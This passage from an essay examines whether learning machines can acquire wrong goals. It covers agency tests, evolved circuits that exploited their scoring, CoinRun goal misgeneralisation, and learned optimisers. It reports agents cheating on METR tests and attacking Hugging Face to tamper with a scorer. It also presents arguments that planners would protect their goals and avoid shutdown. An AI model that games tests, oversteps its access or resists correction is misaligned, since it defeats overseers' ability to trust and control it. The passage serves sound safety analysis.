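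A thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on whenever the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues make a similar argument about reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because training in a changed environment would produce different behaviour, but the finished policy, the fixed set of responses that training leaves behind, generally is not. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

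The test has weaknesses too. Its result depends on which variables the investigator includes, and the proof that it identifies agents correctly assumes that agents always choose the best available action. The investigator must also be able to run the experiments, or at least predict their results reliably. But the test comes closer than the intentional stance to what the second premise requires, because that premise is about what a system does when its old behaviour stops working.

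### From a rolling ball to a bacterium

The table applies the three accounts to five systems. The conclusions about falling objects and thermostats come from the works themselves, and the others are inferred from the same reasoning.

| System | Dennett's intentional stance | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolling downhill | No use | Device | Not an agent |
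| Thermostat | Barely useful | Near even odds | Only with its designers |
| Self-adjusting resistor network | Barely useful | Near even odds | Only with its supervisor |
| Physical reinforcement learner with actuators | Useful | Agent, even with learning off | Agent only while learning |
| Bacterium | Useful | Probably an agent | The lineage, perhaps not the single cell |

A ball rolling downhill is an easy case of a system without a goal, because it responds only to the slope directly beneath it. If someone digs a hollow halfway down, the ball rolls in and stays there, although another route would have taken it to the bottom. The voltages in a resistor network also respond only to local conditions, so the fact that they minimise a quantity is not evidence that the network has a goal.

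Dillavou and Mishra note that these networks can retrain after damage. If someone cuts out a resistor during training, the others readjust until the output is back at its target, so the network reaches the same result by different means. This looks a lot like having a goal, but it happens only while a supervisor holds the outputs near the target. It also has a limit much like the thermostat's. If someone reversed the circuits that update the resistors, each correction would push the output further from the target, and only a person would notice and rewire them. Describing the network in terms of a target isn't much simpler either, because the rule that every resistor follows is just as short.

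None of the work discussed here describes a machine that moves about and uses a network of this kind to learn from reward, but the parts exist separately. *Metamaterials that learn to change shape* (2025) demonstrates a robotic material that learns shapes by contrastive learning. With 11 units, it formed the letters of the word "LEARN". It can also move along a surface, but it learns from examples of the desired shape, not from reward. *Neuromorphic Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion Control on Uneven Terrain* (2026) trains a walking controller for a four-legged robot by equilibrium propagation, a close relative of the contrastive rule. The controller did about as well as a conventionally trained one, and the paper presents it as a step towards neuromorphic hardware.

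Suppose engineers combine these pieces in a small wheeled machine and reward it for reaching one corner of a room. Someone then swaps the leads to its motors, so that the command for left turns it right. With learning on, the machine collects less reward, its scores shift, and after bumping into some walls it reaches the corner again. It passes the causal test, and the outcome it brings about is in the outside world. With learning off, it keeps turning the wrong way indefinitely. But before the swap, an observer who watched it drive to the corner from all over the room with learning off would have had good reason to call it an agent.

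This is the main disagreement among the accounts, and it matters for control. If people find a way to block a machine that no longer learns, the block should keep working, but a machine that is still learning may find a way around it. Failing the causal test does not make a machine safe, though, because training can prepare a fixed policy for an enormous range of situations. The Go network, for example, can respond to positions its makers never saw, even though the network itself no longer changes.

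If a chemical that a bacterium swims towards as food became poisonous, the cell might well keep swimming towards it and die. Over many generations, mutation and selection would favour cells that avoid the chemical, so the lineage would adapt even though the individual cell did not. Evolution has the role here that designers have for the thermostat, but nobody is designing the bacterium. Some biologists and engineers think that this difference is decisive.

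### Goals that belong to the system

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that people are wrong to focus their worry on intelligence, because no level of intelligence motivates a machine to do anything. He defines agency as the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions, which so far people have observed only in living things. His definition, adapted from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, requires that a system make the compounds it needs for its own upkeep, capture energy from its surroundings to do physical work, and reproduce. A bacterium does all of this, while a virus outside a cell does none of it, although it too carries genetic information. Current machines pursue goals that people assign to them, so they are not agents in this strong sense.

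Hossaini's second claim is that strong agency needs very little intelligence. Bacteria, slime moulds and insects evolved it, and much of their apparently clever behaviour comes from how their bodies fit their surroundings. Bees can solve counting tasks without any concept of number by flying past the targets in a particular pattern. In 1998, researchers described a crude robot with a simple neural network that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, helped by its limited vision and movement. Hossaini suggests that if a machine like that could produce its own replacements, it could do widespread harm, as smallpox and zebra mussels have.

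His choice of smallpox is awkward because smallpox is a virus, and by his own account a virus lacks the energy processing that makes a bacterium an agent. Smallpox was still deadly, so the example supports his claim that harm does not require intelligence, but it also suggests that harm does not require strong agency.

*Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2024) contrasts living things with machines. A living cell pursues its own goals and can reach the same goal by different means, while a graphics processor removed from its computer sits inert until someone puts it back. A resistor removed from the Pennsylvania network would be just as inert, even with its updating circuit attached, because it would have no clamped state to compare with. Having parts with their own goals also has a drawback. Bennett notes that cells can become cancerous when they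 lose contact with the collective they belong to, so a body made of such parts always runs some risk that they will act against it.

The most detailed theory of how a goal could become a system's own comes from van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*. It starts with ordinary natural selection. An organism has a true fitness, which he defines as its expected rate of reproduction at that moment, and lineages with higher fitness spread. Nothing in this process is a goal, because selection only looks purposeful to someone who examines the results afterwards. Van Hateren then proposes that organisms also carry an internal estimate of their own fitness, spread throughout the body, and that this estimate controls how much they change at random:

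amount of random change ∝ 1 / estimated fitness

When the estimate is high, the organism is doing well and changes little. When it is low, staying the same probably means extinction, so the organism risks large random changes. Most of them make matters worse, which lowers the estimate and causes more change. Once a change helps, the estimate rises and the organism stays roughly as it is. It therefore tends to settle in states where the estimate is high, and van Hateren calls a high estimate the organism's ultimate goal. Finding food and avoiding danger are sub-goals that serve it. He reports that the mechanism works in evolutionary simulations, both across generations and within a lifetime. The simulations show that a system can work this way, but they don't show that bacteria or people do.

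The theory also explains how an organism can be wrong. The estimate is about fitness because lineages whose estimates stopped tracking fitness would have died out. But the estimate can still be inaccurate, and it can include factors that don't affect reproduction.

Van Hateren sees no acceptable way to build this into a machine. Engineers would have to make the machine reproduce fully autonomously, including gathering materials and energy, design a structure that could keep evolving indefinitely, and supply a working first version of the fitness estimate. If they succeeded, the machines would sometimes multiply exponentially, which he calls a plague, and would compete with living things, including people. Their overall goal would be fast reproduction, which has nothing to do with human goals and so would probably not be aligned with them.

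The last step is plausible, but the theory only gives a reason to expect misalignment. Showing that harm would follow takes a separate argument about scale. Lichen also has a goal independent of human goals, which is to reproduce, and people hardly notice. Such a goal leads to conflict when machines and people need the same materials, energy or space, and how serious the conflict gets depends on how fast the machines can spread.

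### Useful or autonomous

Together, these accounts suggest that a useful machine would have only goals that come from people, and that nobody would have a reason to build a machine with goals of its own. Van Hateren comes close to this view when he says that the goals of robots bred for human purposes remain "parasitic on human goals". If these were the only two possibilities, people could avoid the danger by not building self-reproducing machines.

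Farm animals are a counterexample to the claim that systems with their own goals are useless. Cattle maintain themselves, reproduce and have goals that do not come from farmers, yet people have profited from them for thousands of years by controlling their breeding and food. Van Hateren concedes this in a footnote. He adds that intelligent agents capable of symbolic reasoning would presumably resist such treatment and might sabotage the goals people imposed, and that treating them this way would be unethical. He may be right about very capable machines, but Hossaini is concerned with machines about as clever as a slime mould, and for those the comparison with livestock is fair.

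A system may also move from one category to the other. Suppose engineers replace the fitness estimate with an assigned goal, such as moving quickly across a floor. If the machine reproduces and can change every part of itself, it can also change whatever encodes that goal, and variants that favour reproduction will leave more descendants. Van Hateren argues that the assigned goal would then gradually but inevitably turn into reproduction, unless engineers could isolate it from change or people controlled the machine's reproduction. He expects the shift to be slow in something like a bacterium and much faster in an intelligent machine, which must constantly revise its sub-goals. This does not apply to the nanowire or resistor networks, because they do not reproduce.

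The bigger problem with the dilemma is that it assumes borrowed goals are harmless. The wheeled machine in the earlier example took its goal entirely from a reward that engineers wrote. If somebody blocks its usual route, it will learn another, and if shoving people clears the way, it may learn to shove. The danger to the person in its way is the same wherever the goal came from. Kenton and colleagues give two general reasons for concern about goal-directed systems, and both apply to borrowed goals. Goal-directed behaviour can go badly wrong in conditions that the designers did not anticipate, and a system may pursue instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or preserving itself, because they help with whatever else it is doing. Training can also instil a goal that the makers did not intend.

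The loss-of-control argument therefore requires goals only in the behavioural sense. A sceptic may be right that a machine doesn't *really* want anything, and van Hateren's theory gives that claim a precise meaning, but the claim alone is no reason to think the machine will stop.

The biological view does help explain what a machine needs to keep running when people withdraw their support. A bacterium finds its own energy and repairs itself, whereas the wheeled machine needs somebody to supply power, spare parts and, if it is to keep learning, reward. Physical networks could become slightly more like organisms in this respect. The Pennsylvania group has already built in a bias towards low-power solutions, and Dillavou and Mishra suggest also steering a network towards states that withstand damage better. A network trained that way would protect itself in a modest sense, because people had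 trained it to. It would still stop working when someone unplugged it, unless it had also learned to keep people from doing so or to find power elsewhere.

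## How a trained system can end up with the wrong goal

The third premise is that a system's goal can differ from what its makers intended. Training can cause this in two ways. Suppose engineers want the wheeled machine to reach one corner of a room. To detect its arrival, they put a lamp in that corner and reward the machine whenever its light sensor reads high. The machine may learn to park under a desk lamp on the other side of the room. This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a training target that is a poor measure of what people wanted.

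Now suppose the engineers measure arrival properly, with a pressure plate in the corner, but the lamp still stands there throughout training. The machine may learn to drive towards the lamp. Nobody will notice until somebody moves the lamp, and then the machine will steer skilfully to the wrong place. In this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the training target is right, but the system learns a different goal that coincides with it only during training.

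People can tell reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation by checking the reward. As Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a system that exploits a badly specified reward still scores well on it, while a system with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly once conditions change. People can address reward hacking with a better measurement, and goal misgeneralisation by sometimes moving the lamp during training.

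### Thompson's tone detector

Trained hardware surprised its makers long before anyone built a contrastive network. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes how Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose small logic cells take their functions and connections from a memory that a computer can rewrite. The circuit was confined to a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's 64-by-64 array, and a string of 1,800 bits fixed what those 100 cells did. Thompson allowed no clock and no outside components. Many people thought the task was impossible, because the periods of the tones are about a hundred thousand times longer than the few nanoseconds a signal takes to cross one cell.

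The computer started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while an instrument called an integrator added up the output voltage during each burst. The score was

fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

A circuit scored well if its average output differed between the tones, in either direction. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from higher-ranking parents, with an average of 2.7 random mutations each.

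The constants *k₁* and *k₂* correct a small case of reward hacking. The integrator gave a reading about 0.7 per cent higher for an unaltered copy of the 1 kHz tone than for one of the 10 kHz tone. Without a correction, a circuit that just connected its input to its output would get a small score, and Thompson found that evolution then got stuck on these useless circuits. He chose the constants so that these circuits scored zero.

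The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best one roughly copied its input, and by generation 1,400 its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with waveforms that would have looked absurd to a digital designer. The behaviour looked right on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

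Thompson then froze cells at constant values, one after another, and found that only 32 mattered. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit perform worse. Freezing one of them degraded performance severely, although no other cell used its output. He suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Nobody had specified these effects, and a conventional designer would have tried to exclude them.

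The circuit worked at the temperatures in which it had evolved, roughly 26°C to 36°C. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C, the output for the 10 kHz tone kept dropping briefly to zero instead of staying at 5 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped up at intervals instead of staying at zero. He also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip, where the circuit that had been the best lost about 7 per cent of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

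Thompson got the circuit he wanted, one that separated two tones, but it worked in a surprising way. When conditions changed, the circuit became worse at this task but did not switch to a different one.

### The oscillator that was a radio

In a later experiment the score and the makers' intention did come apart. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio*, describe how Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal, from ten transistors. It was to run at 25 kHz without capacitors, the components that normally set the timing. The transistors plugged into a board of electronic switches, which a computer could set so as to connect them in any combination. For frequencies above 60 Hz the score was

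fitness = a + k (f_min / f_max) (f_target − | f_target − f |)

where *a* is the amplitude of the output, *f* its average frequency over 20 samples taken within two milliseconds, *f_min* and *f_max* the lowest and highest of those samples, and *k* a constant. The fraction rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when the frequency is on target. The amplitude earned points even when the output was just noise. Layzell had found in preliminary runs that transistors hardly ever begin to oscillate by chance, so he rewarded any amplification in order to get evolution started.

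Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored highly even though an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and these waves were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The circuit board's metal tracks worked as an aerial and fed into an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms, which is the kind of input a radio receiver needs.

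Even the circuits that did oscillate depended on their surroundings. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 per cent. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench. Reloading a stopped circuit restarted it, provided the computer set the switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, Layzell had evolved circuits that worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because they used it as a path to 0 volts.

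The radio is a clear case of reward hacking by a selection process, since the rule rewarded something nobody wanted. But it is not a case of a machine with the wrong goal, because nothing in the circuit would have searched for another signal if someone had switched off the neighbouring computers. Both experiments show unintended solutions, but neither shows the unintended goals that the third premise requires.

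### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues produced an unintended goal in a neural network trained to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. They trained the network on levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The network still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

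They then made the wall permeable to test whether the network had learned to reach the wall or simply to move right. The network reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, which suggests it had learned to move right. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The part that chose the moves and the part that estimated reward had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

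The same thing happened in other games. A network trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner after the experimenters moved the cheese. Another, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. In a third game, the reward came from opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, the network went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

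Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for a trained system to end up with the wrong goal. Training must be varied enough for the system's abilities to work in new settings, because otherwise the system fails there. There must also be a substitute goal that correlates with the reward in training but not later. They add that these conditions don't guarantee a wrong goal, because the system might still learn the intended one. Much depends on whether the intended goal or the substitute is easier to learn.

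Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the network go for it much more reliably. In a replication, Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the network to find it anywhere. The original training levels had also varied greatly in layout and enemies, but the coin was always at the end. To choose what to vary, developers have to guess which coincidence will matter.

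"Goal" may be too strong a word for what the network learned. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) examined a CoinRun network's internal state and found signs that it did not represent the coin at all. If so, the network could not have preferred the wall to the coin. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) found that a network with standard training got the coin on 59 per cent of levels, against 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent, and even that small advantage could have come from avoiding lava and monsters. In one case the network jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it. A corrected version got the coin on 65 per cent of levels and turned back for it in the same situation.

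These findings count against picturing the network as a creature with a secret preference. They matter less for the behavioural definition of a goal, because the network still reached the right-hand end in a wide range of levels. Langosco and colleagues also applied the agent-or-device calculation of Orseau and colleagues to policies in a small grid world. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that steered reliably to the wrong square was an agent, and about 0.07 for one that got lost.

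### Learned optimisers

Two years before the CoinRun experiment, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described a more troubling possibility. The paper distinguishes what people or training have optimised a system *for* from what the system itself optimises. A designer searches for a bottle cap shape that will keep water in, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. A learned optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, is a trained system that searches through possible actions or plans and picks those that score well on a criterion represented inside it.

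No programmer writes the internal criterion that a trained system uses to choose its actions. Training keeps whatever version of the system produces good results, so the criterion only has to agree with the training target on the cases that come up in training. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a network learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Its criterion could be "reach a door" or "reach something red", and both would work equally well in training. If the doors are later blue and the mazes contain other red objects, a network with the second criterion will plan efficient routes to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced brains that can decide against having children. They offer the comparison only as an evocative analogy.

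A learned optimiser with the wrong criterion would be worse than a network with a bad habit, because its search could find ways of reaching the wrong end that never came up in training. In 2019 the idea that training might produce such an optimiser was a hypothesis, and the CoinRun experiments did not confirm it. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate learned optimisation, and that goals can misgeneralise without it.

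### Software agents that went after the score

More recent evidence comes from AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks on a computer. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on its attempt to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly cheated, which METR defines as raising its score by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended heavily on how it counted these attempts.

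| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR can measure reliably |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, but it found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The behaviour looks like reward hacking, but the tests alone are not enough to determine where it came from. Earlier training may have rewarded cheating that nobody caught, or the reward may have been sound and the model may still have learned to get the tests to pass rather than do the work its makers intended. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

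In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined the agents' written reasoning to find out why they had joined in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Other agents were looking for the solution to a particular task, or for credentials and shared computing resources. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

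If those stated reasons are accurate, this case fits the third premise much better than an evolved radio does. The agents changed their actions to reach an outcome, but that outcome was a score rather than the work it stood for. They harmed Hugging Face because it seemed to offer information about the scorer, which required no hostility toward the company.

The finding warrants caution. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to review the records, although that model had itself taken part in the activity, and that they were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied to them. Greenblatt estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity and an internal OpenAI model for most of the rest. How training produced the motive is also unknown, so nobody can yet say which of the two failures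 this was. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour or it emerged unexpectedly.

### Training the failures out

A study from the AI company Anthropic gives some reason to think that developers can correct failures like these once they know about them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work as researchers on ten problems, among them deception, power seeking and reward hacking. Each agent read the literature, devised a training method, spent about half an hour of computing time applying it to a small language model, and then saw how the model scored on three to five safety tests. For each test they calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

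closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each test, which for two tests is the square root of their product. A method that closed half the gap on one test and none on the other therefore scored √(0.5 × 0), or zero. This made it hard to do well by exploiting the weaknesses of a single test.

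The agents reduced all ten failures. The improvements held on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best methods beat the best human ones on those seven, although the humans had no chance to revise theirs. When the agents had only one test to optimise, the result did not generalise. The problem in CoinRun was similar, because a single measure leaves room for a coincidence that several measures would expose.

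The study is good evidence that a wrong goal need not be permanent, but it covers only failures for which a test already existed. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Monitors caught the automated researchers reward hacking in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4 per cent). In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reports came from these runs.

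In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues worry about research that is hard for people to check. Its results could look compelling but contain mistakes that both humans and agents miss, which would leave developers confident in a misaligned system. Chen and colleagues accept that their own results may not extend to such research.

### What carries over to physical learners

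Physical learners today are probably too small for the worst of these failures. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a learned optimiser could in principle arise in any sufficiently expressive system, but it would need enough capacity to represent a criterion and search through plans. The Pennsylvania group's 32 transistors have little capacity for either. The simulated language network is much larger, but it connects inputs directly to outputs, with no intermediate stage where a plan could form.

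The tasks are also simple enough for people to check completely. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an engineer can test them all and catch any wrong rule. When a network takes its inputs from sensors in a room, there are too many possible inputs to test, and a wrong rule could go unnoticed.

Goal misgeneralisation needs very little capacity, and a circuit of three resistors is enough to show how it starts. Suppose the wheeled machine has a sensor that detects the corner and gives a voltage *A*, and a light sensor that gives a voltage *B*. A resistor runs from each sensor to a shared output point, and a third runs from there to 0 V. With conductances *G_A*, *G_B* and *G_0*, the output is

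V = (G_A A + G_B B) / (G_A + G_B + G_0)

The engineers want the output to be half of *A*, as a signal to drive forward. Throughout training the lamp stands in the corner, so *A* and *B* are always equal. Every circuit in which *G_A* + *G_B* = *G_0* then gives the right answer, including these three:

| G_A, G_B, G_0 | Training (A = 1, B = 1) | Corner without the lamp (A = 1, B = 0) | Lamp somewhere else (A = 0, B = 1) |
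|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, 0.1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1, 1.9, 2 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.475 |

The first circuit steers by the corner and the last by the lamp, but both get the same scores in the training room. The contrastive rule doesn't favor either signal. The two sensor resistors have the same voltage as each other in both the free and the clamped state, so the rule changes them by equal amounts and preserves any existing difference between them. Chance differences between the components therefore decide which signal the machine follows.

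Device noise makes this worse, and a finished software model has no close parallel because its stored numbers do not change. If noise raises *G_B* a little and lowers *G_A* by the same amount, the output in the training room stays the same, so nothing pushes the two values back. Similar drift was harmless in the Pennsylvania group's voltage divider, but in the wheeled machine it could move the circuit from the first row of the table towards the last after it had passed every test. This conclusion comes from arithmetic rather than an experiment, and it applies only while the lamp and the corner stay together. Moving the lamp during training would give the rule an error to correct.

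Most noise and ageing would make the machine worse at its job rather than give it a wrong goal. A leaking capacitor or a dissolving silver filament will usually spoil the output in familiar conditions too, and people will notice, as Thompson did with his heated chip. In Langosco and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of capability. It can cause accidents, but a machine that has lost its skills is poorly equipped to pursue any goal, including a wrong one.

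Reward hacking carries over more directly, because a physical learner is in the same room as the equipment that scores it. Chen and colleagues could use the operating system to keep the automated researchers away from the hidden test, but Layzell had no such barrier between his circuits and his oscilloscope. Bird and Layzell conclude that evolution in real hardware may exploit any physical effect that can influence a circuit's behaviour, including effects from its surroundings. Simulation is a weak check on this, because the programmer has to decide in advance which effects to include. When Bird and Layzell simulated the evolved oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected to find, the simulated circuits did not oscillate.

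A material that rewires itself under reward would be even more susceptible to such effects, and one existed in 1958. Bird and Layzell describe how the British cybernetician Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution. Threads of iron grew along the paths of greatest current and dissolved when the current stopped. When the device did what its user wanted, the user rewarded it with more current, which let more threads grow. In about half a day it could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Pask grew others that detected magnetism or acidity. He seems to have trained a self-wiring material decades before anyone studied nanowire networks, though only for very simple tasks.

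Pask's user chose what to reward but not how the threads would achieve it. The threads responded to vibration, temperature, chemistry and magnetic fields all at once. If a pump had run whenever the 100 Hz tone played, the threads might have grown sensitive to the pump, and the user would have kept rewarding them with current.

Thompson proposed a remedy similar to placing the coins randomly. He planned to score each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with varying voltages, so that a circuit that relied on one chip or one temperature would lose points. He thought there was good reason to expect this to work, but he wasn't certain. The method suits mass-produced chips, which can share one design. Nanowire networks have no common design, so engineers would have to test each network separately under varied conditions and repeat the tests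 as it aged.

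## What self-modification does to a system's goals

The fourth premise is that a system's changes to itself make a wrong goal hard to find and correct. This could happen in two ways. A machine that can predict how a change would affect it may have reason to protect its current goal, even from the people trying to fix it. A machine that changes without predicting the effects may gradually lose its goal, and after people correct it, it may drift again.

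### Why a planner would protect its goal

Suppose the wheeled machine from the earlier examples can plan, and has learned to drive to the lamp when its engineers wanted it to drive to the corner. The engineers notice and prepare to retrain it. If the machine can predict that retraining will make it ignore the lamp, then retraining is a bad outcome by its current goal, and anything that prevents retraining is useful. The machine needs only a goal about the future and a reasonably good prediction for this, not pride or fear.

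In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system has a drive to keep its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still work towards it (summarised in Everitt, Filan and colleagues' 2016 paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom built a broader thesis, instrumental convergence, on the same idea. It holds that some means serve so many different ends that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives Bostrom's list as self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. On Bostrom's account, even a system whose only goal was to calculate the digits of π would often have reason to gather unlimited hardware and remove anyone who might interfere.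 He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any intelligence could have any goal. People might therefore be able to guess how such a system would pursue its goal without knowing what the goal was.

An agent's desire to preserve its goal can also discourage it from improving itself. If the agent could not tell how an upgrade would affect its goal, it would have reason to refuse the upgrade. This lends some support to Salib's claim that AI systems would not seek to improve themselves.

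### Three ways of valuing the future

Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues worked out what happens when it doesn't. In their model, at each step the agent acts on the world and chooses the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, and a discount factor makes later steps count for less. The model lets the agent change itself in any way at any time, which overstates what a real machine could do.

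One example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it calculates the value of future outcomes.

Suppose good play earns 0.5 a step on average and careless play earns 0.1. After the replacement, every move scores 1 however well the program plays, so it plays carelessly. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weights on successive steps are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. These add up to 10, so a steady score of 0.5 gives a discounted total of 5.

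| Type of agent | How it scores the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, expecting to go on playing as it does now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, expecting careless play after the change | 5 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general version of each row. A hedonistic agent can do no better than set its utility to 1 forever. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself and may do so by accident. A realistic agent that starts with the best policy for its utility function will only change into versions that also act optimally by that original function. It can still rewrite its code to run faster, but it won't make changes that would leave it with less of what it currently values.

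Omohundro's drive therefore arises only if the agent anticipates what changing itself would do and judges the result by its current goal. A realistic agent is the best of the three if its makers gave it the right utility function, but it is also the one that will resist correction if they did not.

The proof assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it and how. It also covers only changes to the utility function, not to the information that feeds it, so a realistic chess program might protect its goal and still engage in reward hacking, for example by tampering with the board to collect rewards for games it had not won.

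*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require a system to preserve its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal, so she never fails to pursue a goal she has. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replies that Marian goes wrong when she leaves the button alone, because she still wants a blue wall then and is choosing something that will prevent it.

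Much of this dispute is about the word "rational", but for control it matters more which kind of agent people build. Another participant points out that an agent which scores each moment by the goal it will have at that moment would prefer to switch to very easy goals, which is the hedonistic case again. The paper's defender answers that the argument is not a prediction about what AI systems will do, and accepts that they might keep their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. The practical worry therefore remains, because training could lead an agent to judge the future by its present goals whether or not rationality requires it.

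### Counting the outcomes

A machine can keep its goal without resisting shutdown, so self-preservation needs a separate argument. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove mathematically that most goals give an agent reason to avoid shutdown.

A small case shows the idea. An agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or avoid it, after which it can choose either of two others. Nobody knows what the agent values, so let the values of the three outcomes, *X₁* for shutdown and *X₂* and *X₃* for the others, come independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Avoiding shutdown is optimal whenever the best outcome is one of the other two:

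P(avoiding shutdown is optimal) = P(max(X₂, X₃) > X₁) = 2/3

If avoiding shutdown opened up ten outcomes instead of two, the figure would be 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

The theorems count the ways to reorder any given set of values, so they don't need random draws. For example, if shutdown is worth 3 and the other two outcomes are worth 2 and 1, those values can be assigned in six ways. Two put the 3 on shutdown and four put it elsewhere. Turner and colleagues prove results of this form for much more complicated environments. If one action leads to a set of lasting outcomes that contains a copy of what another action leads to, and the agent can't reach those outcomes by a different action, then at least as many reorderings favour the action with the larger set as favour the other. When shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, this tends to favour staying on. In the video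 game Pac-Man, for example, avoiding immediate death is optimal for most possible reward functions, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

They define an agent's power in a given state as its average ability to get what it might want from there:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

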